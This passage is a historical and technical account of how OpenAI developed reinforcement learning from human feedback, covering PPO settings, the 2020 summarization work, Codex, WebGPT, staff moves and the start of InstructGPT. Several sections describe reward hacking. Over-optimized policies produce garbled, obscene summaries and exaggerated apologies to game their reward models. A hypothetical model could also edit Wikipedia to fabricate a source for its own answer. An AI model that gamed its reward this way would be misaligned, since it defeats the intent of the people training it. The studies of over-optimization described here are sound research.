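| Approximate KL divergence from the starting policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

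PyTorch's Adam made some tokens 81% more likely almost immediately, a jump well beyond the clipping range that clipping couldn't prevent. With the smallest GPT-2 model, the two versions of Adam performed roughly the same by the end. With the largest, PyTorch's version caused bigger early spikes, and in one run the divergence reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6.

So even a faithful copy of PPO2's steps could behave differently on another software library. The table of kept steps shows that the GPT-2 team reused PPO2's design, but not that the design would work on text without further tuning.

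The 2023 project tried once to reproduce the smart copier and failed. That attempt would have cost about $3,000 at Amazon's price. In a 2024 follow-up from Hugging Face, Huang and other colleagues had more success with OpenAI's later summarization method. A language model used as a judge chose the best policy's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

### Into summarize-from-feedback and TRL

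OpenAI created a second repository, summarize-from-feedback, in September 2020 for the paper by Stiennon and colleagues. Its code initializes the reward model's final layer randomly, using the same formula as the GPT-2 code. One improvement is that the new program cuts off a summary at the model's end-of-text token, whereas the 2019 program always generated a fixed number of tokens. Another is that the value network starts as a copy of the reward model, so its estimates reflect something about summary quality from the start of training.

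The 2024 reproduction closely follows the 2020 settings apart from the learning rate. It makes four passes over each batch and uses a discount factor of 1 and a clipping range of 0.2 for both the policy and the value network. It fixes β at 0.05, with no controller to adjust it.

Much of this remains in TRL, Hugging Face's free library for training language models after pretraining. Hugging Face's programmers rewrote the code but kept steps that came from a library for games and robots. According to *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's guide to its PPO program, the program is based on the 2024 reproduction. The guide also lists both OpenAI repositories among its references. As of August 2026, the program's default settings still included all the values in the previous paragraph.

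PPO has become less important in TRL. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (March 2026) leaves it off the list of stable methods. The list includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt and needs no value network. TRL keeps PPO in an experimental section, where anything may change or disappear without notice, according to Hugging Face's *TRL* package page. By then people were downloading the library about 3 million times a month, so most of its users probably never ran the PPO code.

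The controller has nearly disappeared too. Lambert traces it in TRL up to version 0.11.4, after which a rewrite removed it. He says most recent training uses a small fixed β or, for many reasoning models, no KL penalty. He attributes the change partly to rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, because they are much harder to exploit than a reward model. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library still offers the controller, and its documentation cites OpenAI's `train_policy.py` as the source.

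## Learning to summarize from human feedback (2020)

In September 2020, a year after the GPT-2 paper, OpenAI published a second attempt at summarization. Ziegler, Radford, Amodei and Christiano worked on both. Stiennon and colleagues kept the basic method of training a reward model on comparisons and then running PPO against it with a KL penalty. They changed most of the rest, largely to fix faults that had shown up in 2019.

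This time OpenAI trained only on Reddit posts, because copying the opening of a news article gives a summary that is hard to beat. It kept 123,169 of about 3 million posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the original poster. It chose this narrow range to limit the effect of length on summary quality.

### Fixing the faults of 2019

The 2019 labelers had worked quickly and favoured copied sentences. For the new project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, according to its *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Hourly pay meant that contractors didn't lose money by reading a long post carefully. The researchers also gave them detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, held one-on-one video calls and kept comparing the contractors' choices with their own.

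Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. In 2019 a labeler and a researcher had agreed on only 38% of Reddit summaries, but they were choosing among four options, so chance would give 25% agreement rather than the 50% expected with two. Adjusted for this, agreement rose from about 17% of the way between chance and perfect agreement to about 54%. The comparison is rough because the summaries also differed, but the improvement is large.

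Online collection had made labels hard to check and bugs hard to trace, so the researchers also switched to collecting labels in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had planned. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons, only slightly more than the 60,000 labels used for each 2019 summarizer, so a larger number of labels can't be the main reason for the better results.

Labelers compared two summaries at a time instead of four. This gives less information per post, but two summaries are easier to check properly. With two options, the reward model's prediction again follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

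Every policy now began with supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries. In 2019, models that first learned to imitate human summaries had copied far less than those trained on human feedback alone. The fine-tuned model also served as the reference model, so the KL penalty kept the policy close to text that looked like a human summary. This probably increased the penalty for copying.

The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters compared with 774 million in 2019. To measure the effect of size, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy at predicting labelers' choices by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1 points.

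Finally, the researchers separated the value network from the policy. When the two shared layers, updates to the value network early in training could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. The ability to share layers had been one reason to use PPO for games, and giving it up meant keeping another full-sized network in memory.

### Results on Reddit and on the news

Labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones that the Reddit users had written.

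| Model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only, 12 billion parameters | 43% |
| Human feedback, 1.3 billion | 61% |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | 70% |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion, adjusted for length | 65% |

The small model trained on feedback easily beat a supervised model almost ten times its size. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training at 6.7 billion parameters, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies learned to write up to the limit. Labelers gave the largest feedback model 7 out of 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries. The feedback model improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes.

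Beating the Reddit users is a weak test, as the summary about "Emma music" suggests, and OpenAI said that its models had probably not reached human level. A more awkward problem is that the judges were OpenAI's own labelers, so a model trained on their preferences had an advantage over one trained to imitate strangers on Reddit. The high agreement with researchers makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the labelers' quirks, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary. To test that, OpenAI would have had to spend the same money on good human-written summaries and fine-tune a model on them, which Stiennon and colleagues said they couldn't afford.

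The news results are somewhat better evidence that the models had learned something general. Without further training, the 6.7-billion-parameter Reddit model summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles almost as well as a model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long. The reward model also agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons of news summaries, nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%).

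Stiennon and colleagues also tested what the reward model had learned. When they swapped who did what in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable when a labeler improved a summary by shortening it, preferring the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and the labels took thousands of hours of contractors' time plus a good deal of the researchers'. OpenAI still considered the method cheaper than getting the same quality from a much bigger model. Its researchers cautioned that the method trains a model towards a given idea of a good answer but doesn't settle whose idea that should be. They could use their own judgment for summaries, but where people disagree more, they thought the affected groups should help define good behaviour and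 do some of the labeling.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) extended the method to whole novels. They trained GPT-3 to summarize short sections, then to summarize those summaries, and so on up to the entire book, so that labelers could judge each step without reading the book. The results matched human-written summaries for only about 5% of books, but labels from people who had read the full book would have cost more than 50 times as much each.

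### Pushing the reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues froze the reward model during every PPO run. Atari agents had already exploited frozen reward models, so the team measured how far they could optimize a policy against the reward model before the summaries got worse.

The researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying β, the weight of the KL penalty, so that some policies could move much further from the supervised model than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones, and the researchers checked the results against the reward model's predictions.

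As the penalty weakened, the reward model's predicted preference kept rising. The labelers' actual preference rose at first, then levelled off and fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with their judgments. Researchers call this *over-optimization*.

A weaker penalty can change which summary gets the higher reward. In a hypothetical example, suppose a good summary scores 2 and the logarithm of its probability ratio to the reference model is 10, while a garbled summary scores 5 and has a logarithm of 200. With β at 0.05, the good summary's reward is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the garbled one's is 5 − 10 = −5. With β at 0.01, the rewards are 1.9 and 3, so training favours the garbled summary.

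In one real example, a 28-year-old Reddit user asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimized policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with an obscene plea for someone to change "this" policy. Its summaries of unrelated posts ended with much the same plea. The most extreme policy had a divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. Over 48 tokens, that is about 5.2 nats per token, so the policy was typically about 180 times as likely as the supervised model to choose each token it wrote.

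According to OpenAI, the best policies earned about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human summaries. One would expect problems to start around that level, because the reward model had almost no higher-scoring human summaries to learn from.

This is the CoastRunners problem again, except that a network had learned the exploited score from people. The reward model was wrong about text unlike anything in its comparisons, much as the 2017 reward model for Pong had overrated endless rallies. The labels were good, and labelers disliked the garbled summaries as soon as they saw them. The copying of 2019 was a different failure, caused by the labels themselves, because labelers liked the copied summaries. Stiennon and colleagues noted that over-optimization also happens with ROUGE, and that other researchers had seen it with learned rewards in robotics.

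### A reward model in place of people

The 2020 experiment produced only one curve because every point on it needed new human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, much as the Atari experiments had used synthetic labels. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the true score.

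They did this both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first term is the early improvement, and b sets how quickly exploitation cancels it. With PPO, a larger reward model left a about the same and made b smaller. The following table applies the PPO formula with invented values, setting a to 1.

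| Divergence | Gold score, smaller reward model (b = 0.4) | Gold score, larger reward model (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 20 nats | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| 100 nats | 0.79 | 3.09 |
| 200 nats | −0.84 | 2.90 |

The smaller model's score peaks at about 20 nats and the larger one's at about 106. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

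They also considered why the true score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose a reward model's score were the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed. Each extra point of predicted score would then raise the true score by half a point on average, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall. They thought the main cause was that the reward model stops working on unusual text. For example, it may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

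Gao and colleagues found, surprisingly, that strengthening the KL penalty had no more effect than ending training early. The policy stopped earlier on the same curve, but the curve was no higher. They warned that this might depend on their settings. Even if it holds generally, the penalty is still useful when the right stopping point is unknown.

The formula also supports OpenAI's decision to collect labels in batches. If researchers cover the same distance in k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final score is b × d × ln k higher than with a single round. That assumes every new reward model is as good as the first, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the one before.

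A gold reward model can't reproduce the failure of 2019, because its scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this, citing the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example of what their experiments leave out.

### What later work has found

Over-optimization also occurs with methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, and used GPT-4 as the judge. But over-optimization is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that is wrong by the same amount on every answer still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting by its score does no harm. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and others in which the true score may rise throughout, fall from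 the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the reward model's errors lie.

Adding comparisons improves results, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao's set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold increase in data. The paper's theory also implies that the safe divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. The experiments also used best-of-n and a similar reweighting of finished answers instead of PPO.

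Gao and colleagues had found that policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that larger policies peaked after fewer training steps when the reward models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 steps. The policy with 4 billion peaked at around step 320, and the smallest two near the end of the run. The results may not conflict, because one study measured divergence and the other counted steps, but the number of steps matters to someone deciding when to stop a run.

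*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more recent exploit, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) revisited OpenAI's Reddit task with a 1-billion-parameter model. A stronger KL penalty again kept the policy closer to its starting point, but it discouraged good changes as much as bad ones. The paper's alternative method suppressed only updates for which the reward model seemed unreliable, and it reached a higher gold score than any penalty weight tested.

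## The end of the robotics team and the move of staff to language models (2020 to 2022)

In October 2020, OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research, having introduced GPT-3 that May and published its summarization paper in September. The public learned of the decision in July 2021, when news outlets reported that Wojciech Zaremba had said on the Gradient Dissent podcast, "I disbanded the robotics team." Zaremba gave no date, but OpenAI gave the October date in a statement to VentureBeat, the technology site that first reported the story. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) covered it for the robotics trade press on 20 July.

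The end of the robotics team helps explain who worked on OpenAI's language models afterwards. It did not lead to the method of training those models from human feedback, because OpenAI had already published two papers on that method by October 2020.

### The robotics team's last paper

In January 2021, three months after the decision, OpenAI published one more robotics paper, *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects on a table. They wanted one policy that could handle many tasks without anyone designing each task or recording demonstrations.

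Two policies, called Alice and Bob, controlled separate copies of the same robot arm. Alice moved the objects around for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement became the goal, so every goal was achievable. Bob then started from the original arrangement and tried to reproduce Alice's. Bob earned 1 point for each object in the right place and 5 more for completing the goal, while Alice earned 5 points if Bob failed. Alice therefore learned to set harder goals as Bob improved.

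When Bob failed, it also trained on a recording of Alice's movements. This imitation sometimes changed Bob's policy too abruptly, so the researchers applied PPO's clipping to it, with the usual range of 0.2. They used PPO for the rest of the training of both policies.

Bob learned to stack blocks, set a table and solve simple puzzles, although the researchers had not included any of these as training tasks. This is good evidence that an agent can generate useful practice for itself. But the researchers tested Bob only in simulation, and every task consisted of matching a given arrangement of objects. Bob could set a table given the finished layout, but its training did not teach it what people use a table for.

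### Zaremba's reasons and the company's

Zaremba's main reason was that robotics, unlike other fields, lacked data for pretraining. He said this was "holding us back," and he no longer thought that self-generated data would be enough.

Zaremba thought that a model with a strong understanding of video would be much easier to train to handle objects, but video needs far more computing power than text. A GPT-2 token takes 16 bits to store, while an uncompressed colour image 300 pixels square takes about 2.2 million bits. He also expected a good video model to be so large that it would be hard to run fast enough to control a robot. He preferred fields with only one or two such problems, and robotics had several at once.

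The decision also depended on OpenAI's goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Zaremba said he still believed in the team's approach and that a robotics company would probably have continued with it. But he thought the approach lacked some of the components needed for AGI.

He also said that if he ran a robotics company, he would choose a simple task with a large market, hire many people to operate robots, record a million examples and train a model on them. He would "double down on supervised learning", which had kept surprising him with how far it went. This was a considerable change of mind, since Dactyl had used no human demonstrations.

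OpenAI gave VentureBeat a different reason, saying that other approaches, "such as reinforcement learning with human feedback", had led to faster progress in its reinforcement learning research. The summarization results from the previous month fit that description. But people can also judge what a robot does, as they had with the simulated backflip in 2017, so human feedback isn't an alternative to robotics. The statement makes more sense together with Zaremba's point about pretraining. GPT-2 needed only 5,000 comparisons to learn a cheerful style because pretraining had already taught it to write, and no robot had comparable pretraining.

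### Cost and commercial pressure

VentureBeat suggested that the decision might reflect "economic realities", though neither Zaremba nor OpenAI's statement mentioned money. The outlet said that robotics is expensive and that other companies had struggled with it. For example, Rethink Robotics had shut down after failing to find a buyer, and Honda had retired its Asimo robot.

Those examples are only loosely relevant because both companies built robots, whereas OpenAI bought a commercially available robotic hand and trained mostly in simulation. Hardware costs probably mattered much less than computing and engineers' time, which OpenAI could use for language models instead.

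The commercial argument is stronger. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the model later that year. By the time of the article, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. The robotic hand, which usually failed to finish a Rubik's cube, had no comparable market. OpenAI's organizational update of December 2020 began its review of the year with GPT-3 and the service that sold access to it.

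Zaremba's remarks also suggest that research and business were hard to separate. He said on Gradient Dissent that work on human feedback had begun for safety reasons but had also made the models more capable. Some aspects of safety had also become commercially important, because it was unclear how to stop a model from offending users or leaking secrets.

GPT-3's success very likely made it easier to give up robotics, though the timing is the main evidence for this. Zaremba's explanation is still credible. He had led the team, found the decision hard and continued to defend the team's approach, so he had little reason to exaggerate its limits. Text and code also had plentiful data and paying customers, so there were both scientific and commercial reasons for the move.

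### Codex

Several members of the robotics team later worked on Codex, a model that writes computer programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types.

To test Codex, the researchers wrote 164 programming problems, each with several automatic tests for checking solutions. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of them and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one working program for 70.2%. Further training on short, correct programs raised these figures to 37.7% and 77.5%.

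Codex learned only by predicting the next token of code that people had written, although the automatic checks could have supplied a reward, as a game's score does. The researchers took the code from 54 million software projects, which gave Codex the huge supply of recorded human work that Zaremba said robotics lacked.

One result complicates his argument about pretraining. Starting from a model pretrained on ordinary text sped up training, but Chen and colleagues were surprised that it didn't improve the final model. They thought the reason might be the large amount of code in the training data. Codex is therefore better evidence for the value of data than of pretraining on text.

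The researchers had collected the code in May 2020, five months before the robotics decision, so OpenAI was already working on this alternative. Zaremba, the last of the paper's 58 authors, said on the podcast that the teams he had been managing besides robotics had made significant progress. Codex was probably one of the projects he meant.

### Verifiers for maths problems

John Schulman, who had led the work on PPO, also moved to language models with several colleagues from reinforcement learning. He, Karl Cobbe, Christopher Hesse and Jacob Hilton had worked together on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that OpenAI released in 2019 to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. All four later worked on *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021).

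The paper used 8,500 school maths problems that take between two and eight steps to solve. A language model can ruin a solution with one mistake, because it has no way to go back and correct it. The researchers therefore trained a second model, called a verifier, to judge solutions:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on solutions written by people.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer.
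3. The verifier learned to predict these marks.
4. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the program chose the one that the verifier scored highest.

The verifier is very similar to the value network in PPO. If the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected return partway through a solution is the probability that the final answer will be right. The verifier predicts that probability after every token, and Cobbe and colleagues described it as a "token-level value function". They also tried a verifier that gave only one score, at the end of the solution. It learned faster at first, but the version that scored every token eventually did better.

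In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide $100 so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The largest fine-tuned model wrote the correct equation, 5x = 100, but gave x as 25 and Jeff's share as $100. When a verifier chose among 100 attempts, the system gave the right answer, $80. Overall, a model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier slightly beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier.

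The method used no policy gradient, so the verifier's scores never changed the model that wrote the solutions, but over-optimization still occurred. Accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell because the search increasingly found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

### WebGPT

The other project by this group looked much more like a game. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions from Reddit. At each step the model received the question and a written description of the current page, and replied with a command, such as searching, clicking a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted.

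Training GPT-3 to use a web browser was similar to what OpenAI had tried with Universe in 2016, but Universe's agents had to learn almost everything from practice or recorded play. GPT-3 could already read and write, though it still had to learn the browser's commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations.

The researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons of answers and trained a reward model on most of them. They then tried using it for PPO with a KL penalty, as in the summarization work, and for best-of-n sampling with up to 64 answers to each question.

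To save time in the PPO runs, the program followed each full episode with 15 shorter ones in which the model only wrote new answers from the passages it had already quoted. This roughly doubled training efficiency, because writing affected the score slightly more than browsing did and took far fewer steps.

PPO helped, but less than best-of-n sampling. People preferred the PPO model's answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time. With best-of-64 sampling instead, the figure was 68%, and adding PPO to it helped little. The final system therefore did not use PPO. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

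Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons why best-of-64 sampling did better than PPO. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more websites, and the reward model could score the results with hindsight. The reward model had also seen few answers from PPO policies, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit. PPO also needed careful tuning, while best-of-n sampling needed none. However, writing 64 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, which matters for a product with many users, and PPO did give some benefit when the model could answer only once.

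The researchers also anticipated a reward exploit. The browser couldn't fill in forms, but if it could, a model might edit Wikipedia to create a convincing source for its own answer. Reinforcement learning would probably encourage this if a model ever did it by chance.

In 2021, people who had built OpenAI's game-playing agents and robots worked on three language projects, and none of the main models in those projects used PPO. Their experience was still useful because they knew how to train large networks, estimate the value of an unfinished attempt and recognize when a policy was exploiting its reward. But once a model could write a decent answer, choosing the best of many attempts was often easier than changing the policy.

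### Where the staff went

Author lists give a rough measure of how many people moved. For six language papers, the next table counts how many authors had also co-written at least one of OpenAI's papers on OpenAI Five, Dactyl, the Rubik's cube or the tabletop arm.

| Language paper | Authors | Also on a game or robotics paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 fine-tuning (2019) | 8 | 0 |
| Summarization (2020) | 9 | 0 |
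| Codex (2021) | 58 | 17 |
| Maths verifiers (2021) | 12 | 4 |
| WebGPT (2021) | 18 | 2 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 20 | 2 |

Eight people wrote the 2019 paper on fine-tuning GPT-2 with human preferences, and none of them had worked on OpenAI Five or either robot-hand paper. Five of them had worked on reinforcement learning in games, but mainly through research on algorithms and human preferences. Alec Radford had co-written the PPO paper. Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano had worked on the 2017 paper on human comparisons, and Geoffrey Irving had worked with Amodei on the 2018 paper that added demonstrations.

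The acknowledgments include two more links to OpenAI Five. Ziegler and colleagues thanked Scott Gray for help with low-precision training, which saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer digits, and Shariq Hashme, at the labeling company Scale, for work on data collection. Both names are on the author list of Berner and colleagues, so Hashme appears to have moved from OpenAI to Scale. Their help was practical and doesn't suggest that either of them designed the method.

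The largest group from games and robotics went to Codex. They make up 17 of the paper's 58 authors, but an author list doesn't show how much each person contributed, and the 17 include Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who helped run the company. The six people credited as equal first authors are better evidence of the move, and three of them came from the earlier projects. Jerry Tworek and Qiming Yuan had worked on the Rubik's cube, and Henrique Ponde de Oliveira Pinto had worked on OpenAI Five and the tabletop arm.

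The author lists also qualify OpenAI's statement about human feedback. Of the 15 people credited on the last robotics paper, six worked on Codex, which used no human feedback. Only Peter Welinder worked on InstructGPT, and only Vineet Kosaraju on WebGPT. Most of the robotics staff who can be traced through these papers therefore went to a project that relied on supervised learning, although human feedback may well have been the more promising direction for the company.

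Lilian Weng was the last author of a January 2022 OpenAI paper on representing text and code as lists of numbers, called embeddings. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor worked with Microsoft researchers on a March 2022 paper about choosing the training settings for a large network by testing them on a small one. One test used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

The next table follows individual careers up to 2022. "Comparisons" refers to the 2017 research on learning from human comparisons.

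| Person | Game or robotics work | Language work to 2022 | Source (author lists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Ray | OpenAI's post on comparisons, Dactyl | Codex, InstructGPT | Andrychowicz and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
| Peter Welinder | Dactyl, Rubik's cube, tabletop arm | Codex, InstructGPT | Akkaya and colleagues; Plappert and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
| John Schulman | TRPO, PPO, Baselines, Procgen | Verifiers, WebGPT, InstructGPT | Cobbe and colleagues; Nakano and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
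| Alec Radford | PPO, Baselines | GPT, GPT-2, 2019 and 2020 feedback papers, Codex | Ziegler and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Tom Brown | Comparisons | 2019 feedback paper, GPT-3 | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Paul Christiano | Comparisons | 2019 and 2020 feedback papers, InstructGPT | Ziegler and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
| Jacob Hilton | Procgen | Verifiers, WebGPT, InstructGPT | Nakano and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
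| Karl Cobbe | Procgen | Verifiers, WebGPT | Cobbe and colleagues; Nakano and colleagues |
| Christopher Hesse | Baselines, OpenAI Five, Procgen | Codex, verifiers, WebGPT | Berner and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Nakano and colleagues |
| Jerry Tworek | Rubik's cube | Codex, verifiers | Akkaya and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Cobbe and colleagues |
| Matthias Plappert | Baselines, Dactyl, Rubik's cube, tabletop arm | Codex, verifiers | Plappert and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Cobbe and colleagues |
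| Bob McGrew | Dactyl, Rubik's cube | Codex | Akkaya and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Lilian Weng | Dactyl, Rubik's cube, tabletop arm | Embeddings | Akkaya and colleagues; Plappert and colleagues; the embeddings paper |
| Jakub Pachocki | OpenAI Five, Dactyl | Training settings for large models | Berner and colleagues; Andrychowicz and colleagues; the paper with Microsoft |
| Szymon Sidor | Baselines, OpenAI Five, Dactyl | Training settings for large models | Berner and colleagues; Andrychowicz and colleagues; the paper with Microsoft |
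| Filip Wolski | PPO, OpenAI Five | On none of these language papers | Berner and colleagues |

Schulman and Hilton are the clearest examples of people who brought experience of reinforcement learning in games directly to InstructGPT. Ray is the only person in the table who worked on human comparisons, robotics and InstructGPT. But neither Ray nor Welinder is among the nine people whom Ouyang and colleagues marked as primary authors. Many experienced engineers moved from the robotics team to OpenAI's language work, but they did not form the core of the InstructGPT team.

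### The departures of 2020 and 2021

As robotics staff joined the language projects, several people who had started the human feedback work were leaving. In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. It credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. They founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

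*Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, collected early reports of other departures, including those of Brown, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. Some of these reports were second-hand, but later papers support several of them. The Codex paper lists Dario Amodei, McCandlish, Joseph and Jared Kaplan as working at Anthropic, and the InstructGPT paper lists Askell as working there too.

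Christiano also left OpenAI in 2021. The InstructGPT paper lists his new employer as the Alignment Research Center. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

One participant in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered what alignment research OpenAI still had. This was a reasonable worry, since only two of the eight people who first trained GPT-2 on human comparisons, Jeffrey Wu and Christiano, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Christiano had left OpenAI by the time it came out.

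InstructGPT had more continuity with the summarization team, four of whose nine members worked on it: Wu, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe. Ouyang and Wu were the paper's first two authors, and Lowe led the InstructGPT team with Jan Leike. Leike had co-written the 2017 paper on human comparisons while at DeepMind, and joined OpenAI in early 2021. In a post from that time, quoted in VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's superalignment team dead in the water after two key departures?*, he praised OpenAI's work on aligning GPT-3 with human preferences and said he was "looking forward to building on it".

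The departures changed who led the work but didn't stop it, because OpenAI had already published the method, released code for it and trained other people to use it.

People who left also continued to influence OpenAI's research. The WebGPT paper thanks Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Amodei for suggesting that the team work on factual mistakes in language models. To describe how they wanted InstructGPT to behave, Ouyang and colleagues borrowed the words "helpful, honest, and harmless" from a 2021 paper by Askell and others.

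## InstructGPT and ChatGPT (2022)

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 through an API, which let customers' programs send text to the model and receive its reply. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, but customers wanted it to do what they asked. When researchers gave it a recipe and asked for a shopping list, it wrote more of the recipe ("Bake, uncovered, at 350°"). When they asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story assignments.

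InstructGPT was OpenAI's name for versions of GPT-3 that it trained to follow instructions. An early version, trained only on human demonstrations, went into beta testing in January 2021. A year later, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on the API, and called this the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues followed in March.

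By then OpenAI also had staff whose job was to turn research into products. One engineering manager joined in October 2020, the month OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research. The manager recalls in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work* that the company's Applied group was brand new at the time.

### Demonstrations and rankings

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own judgments and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the replies.

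Most prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try the models. OpenAI notified them there that it might train on what they typed. At the start of the project, few people were sending instructions to plain GPT-3, so the labelers wrote some themselves. The next table shows the number of training prompts for each step.

| Step | Written by labelers | From customers | Total |
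|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

(The first figure overstates the variety, because the researchers made several prompts out of some instructions by attaching different examples.)

In the first step, labelers wrote good answers and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The researchers trained it for 16 passes over this data. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting labelers' answers it hadn't seen, but people still preferred answers from models trained for longer.

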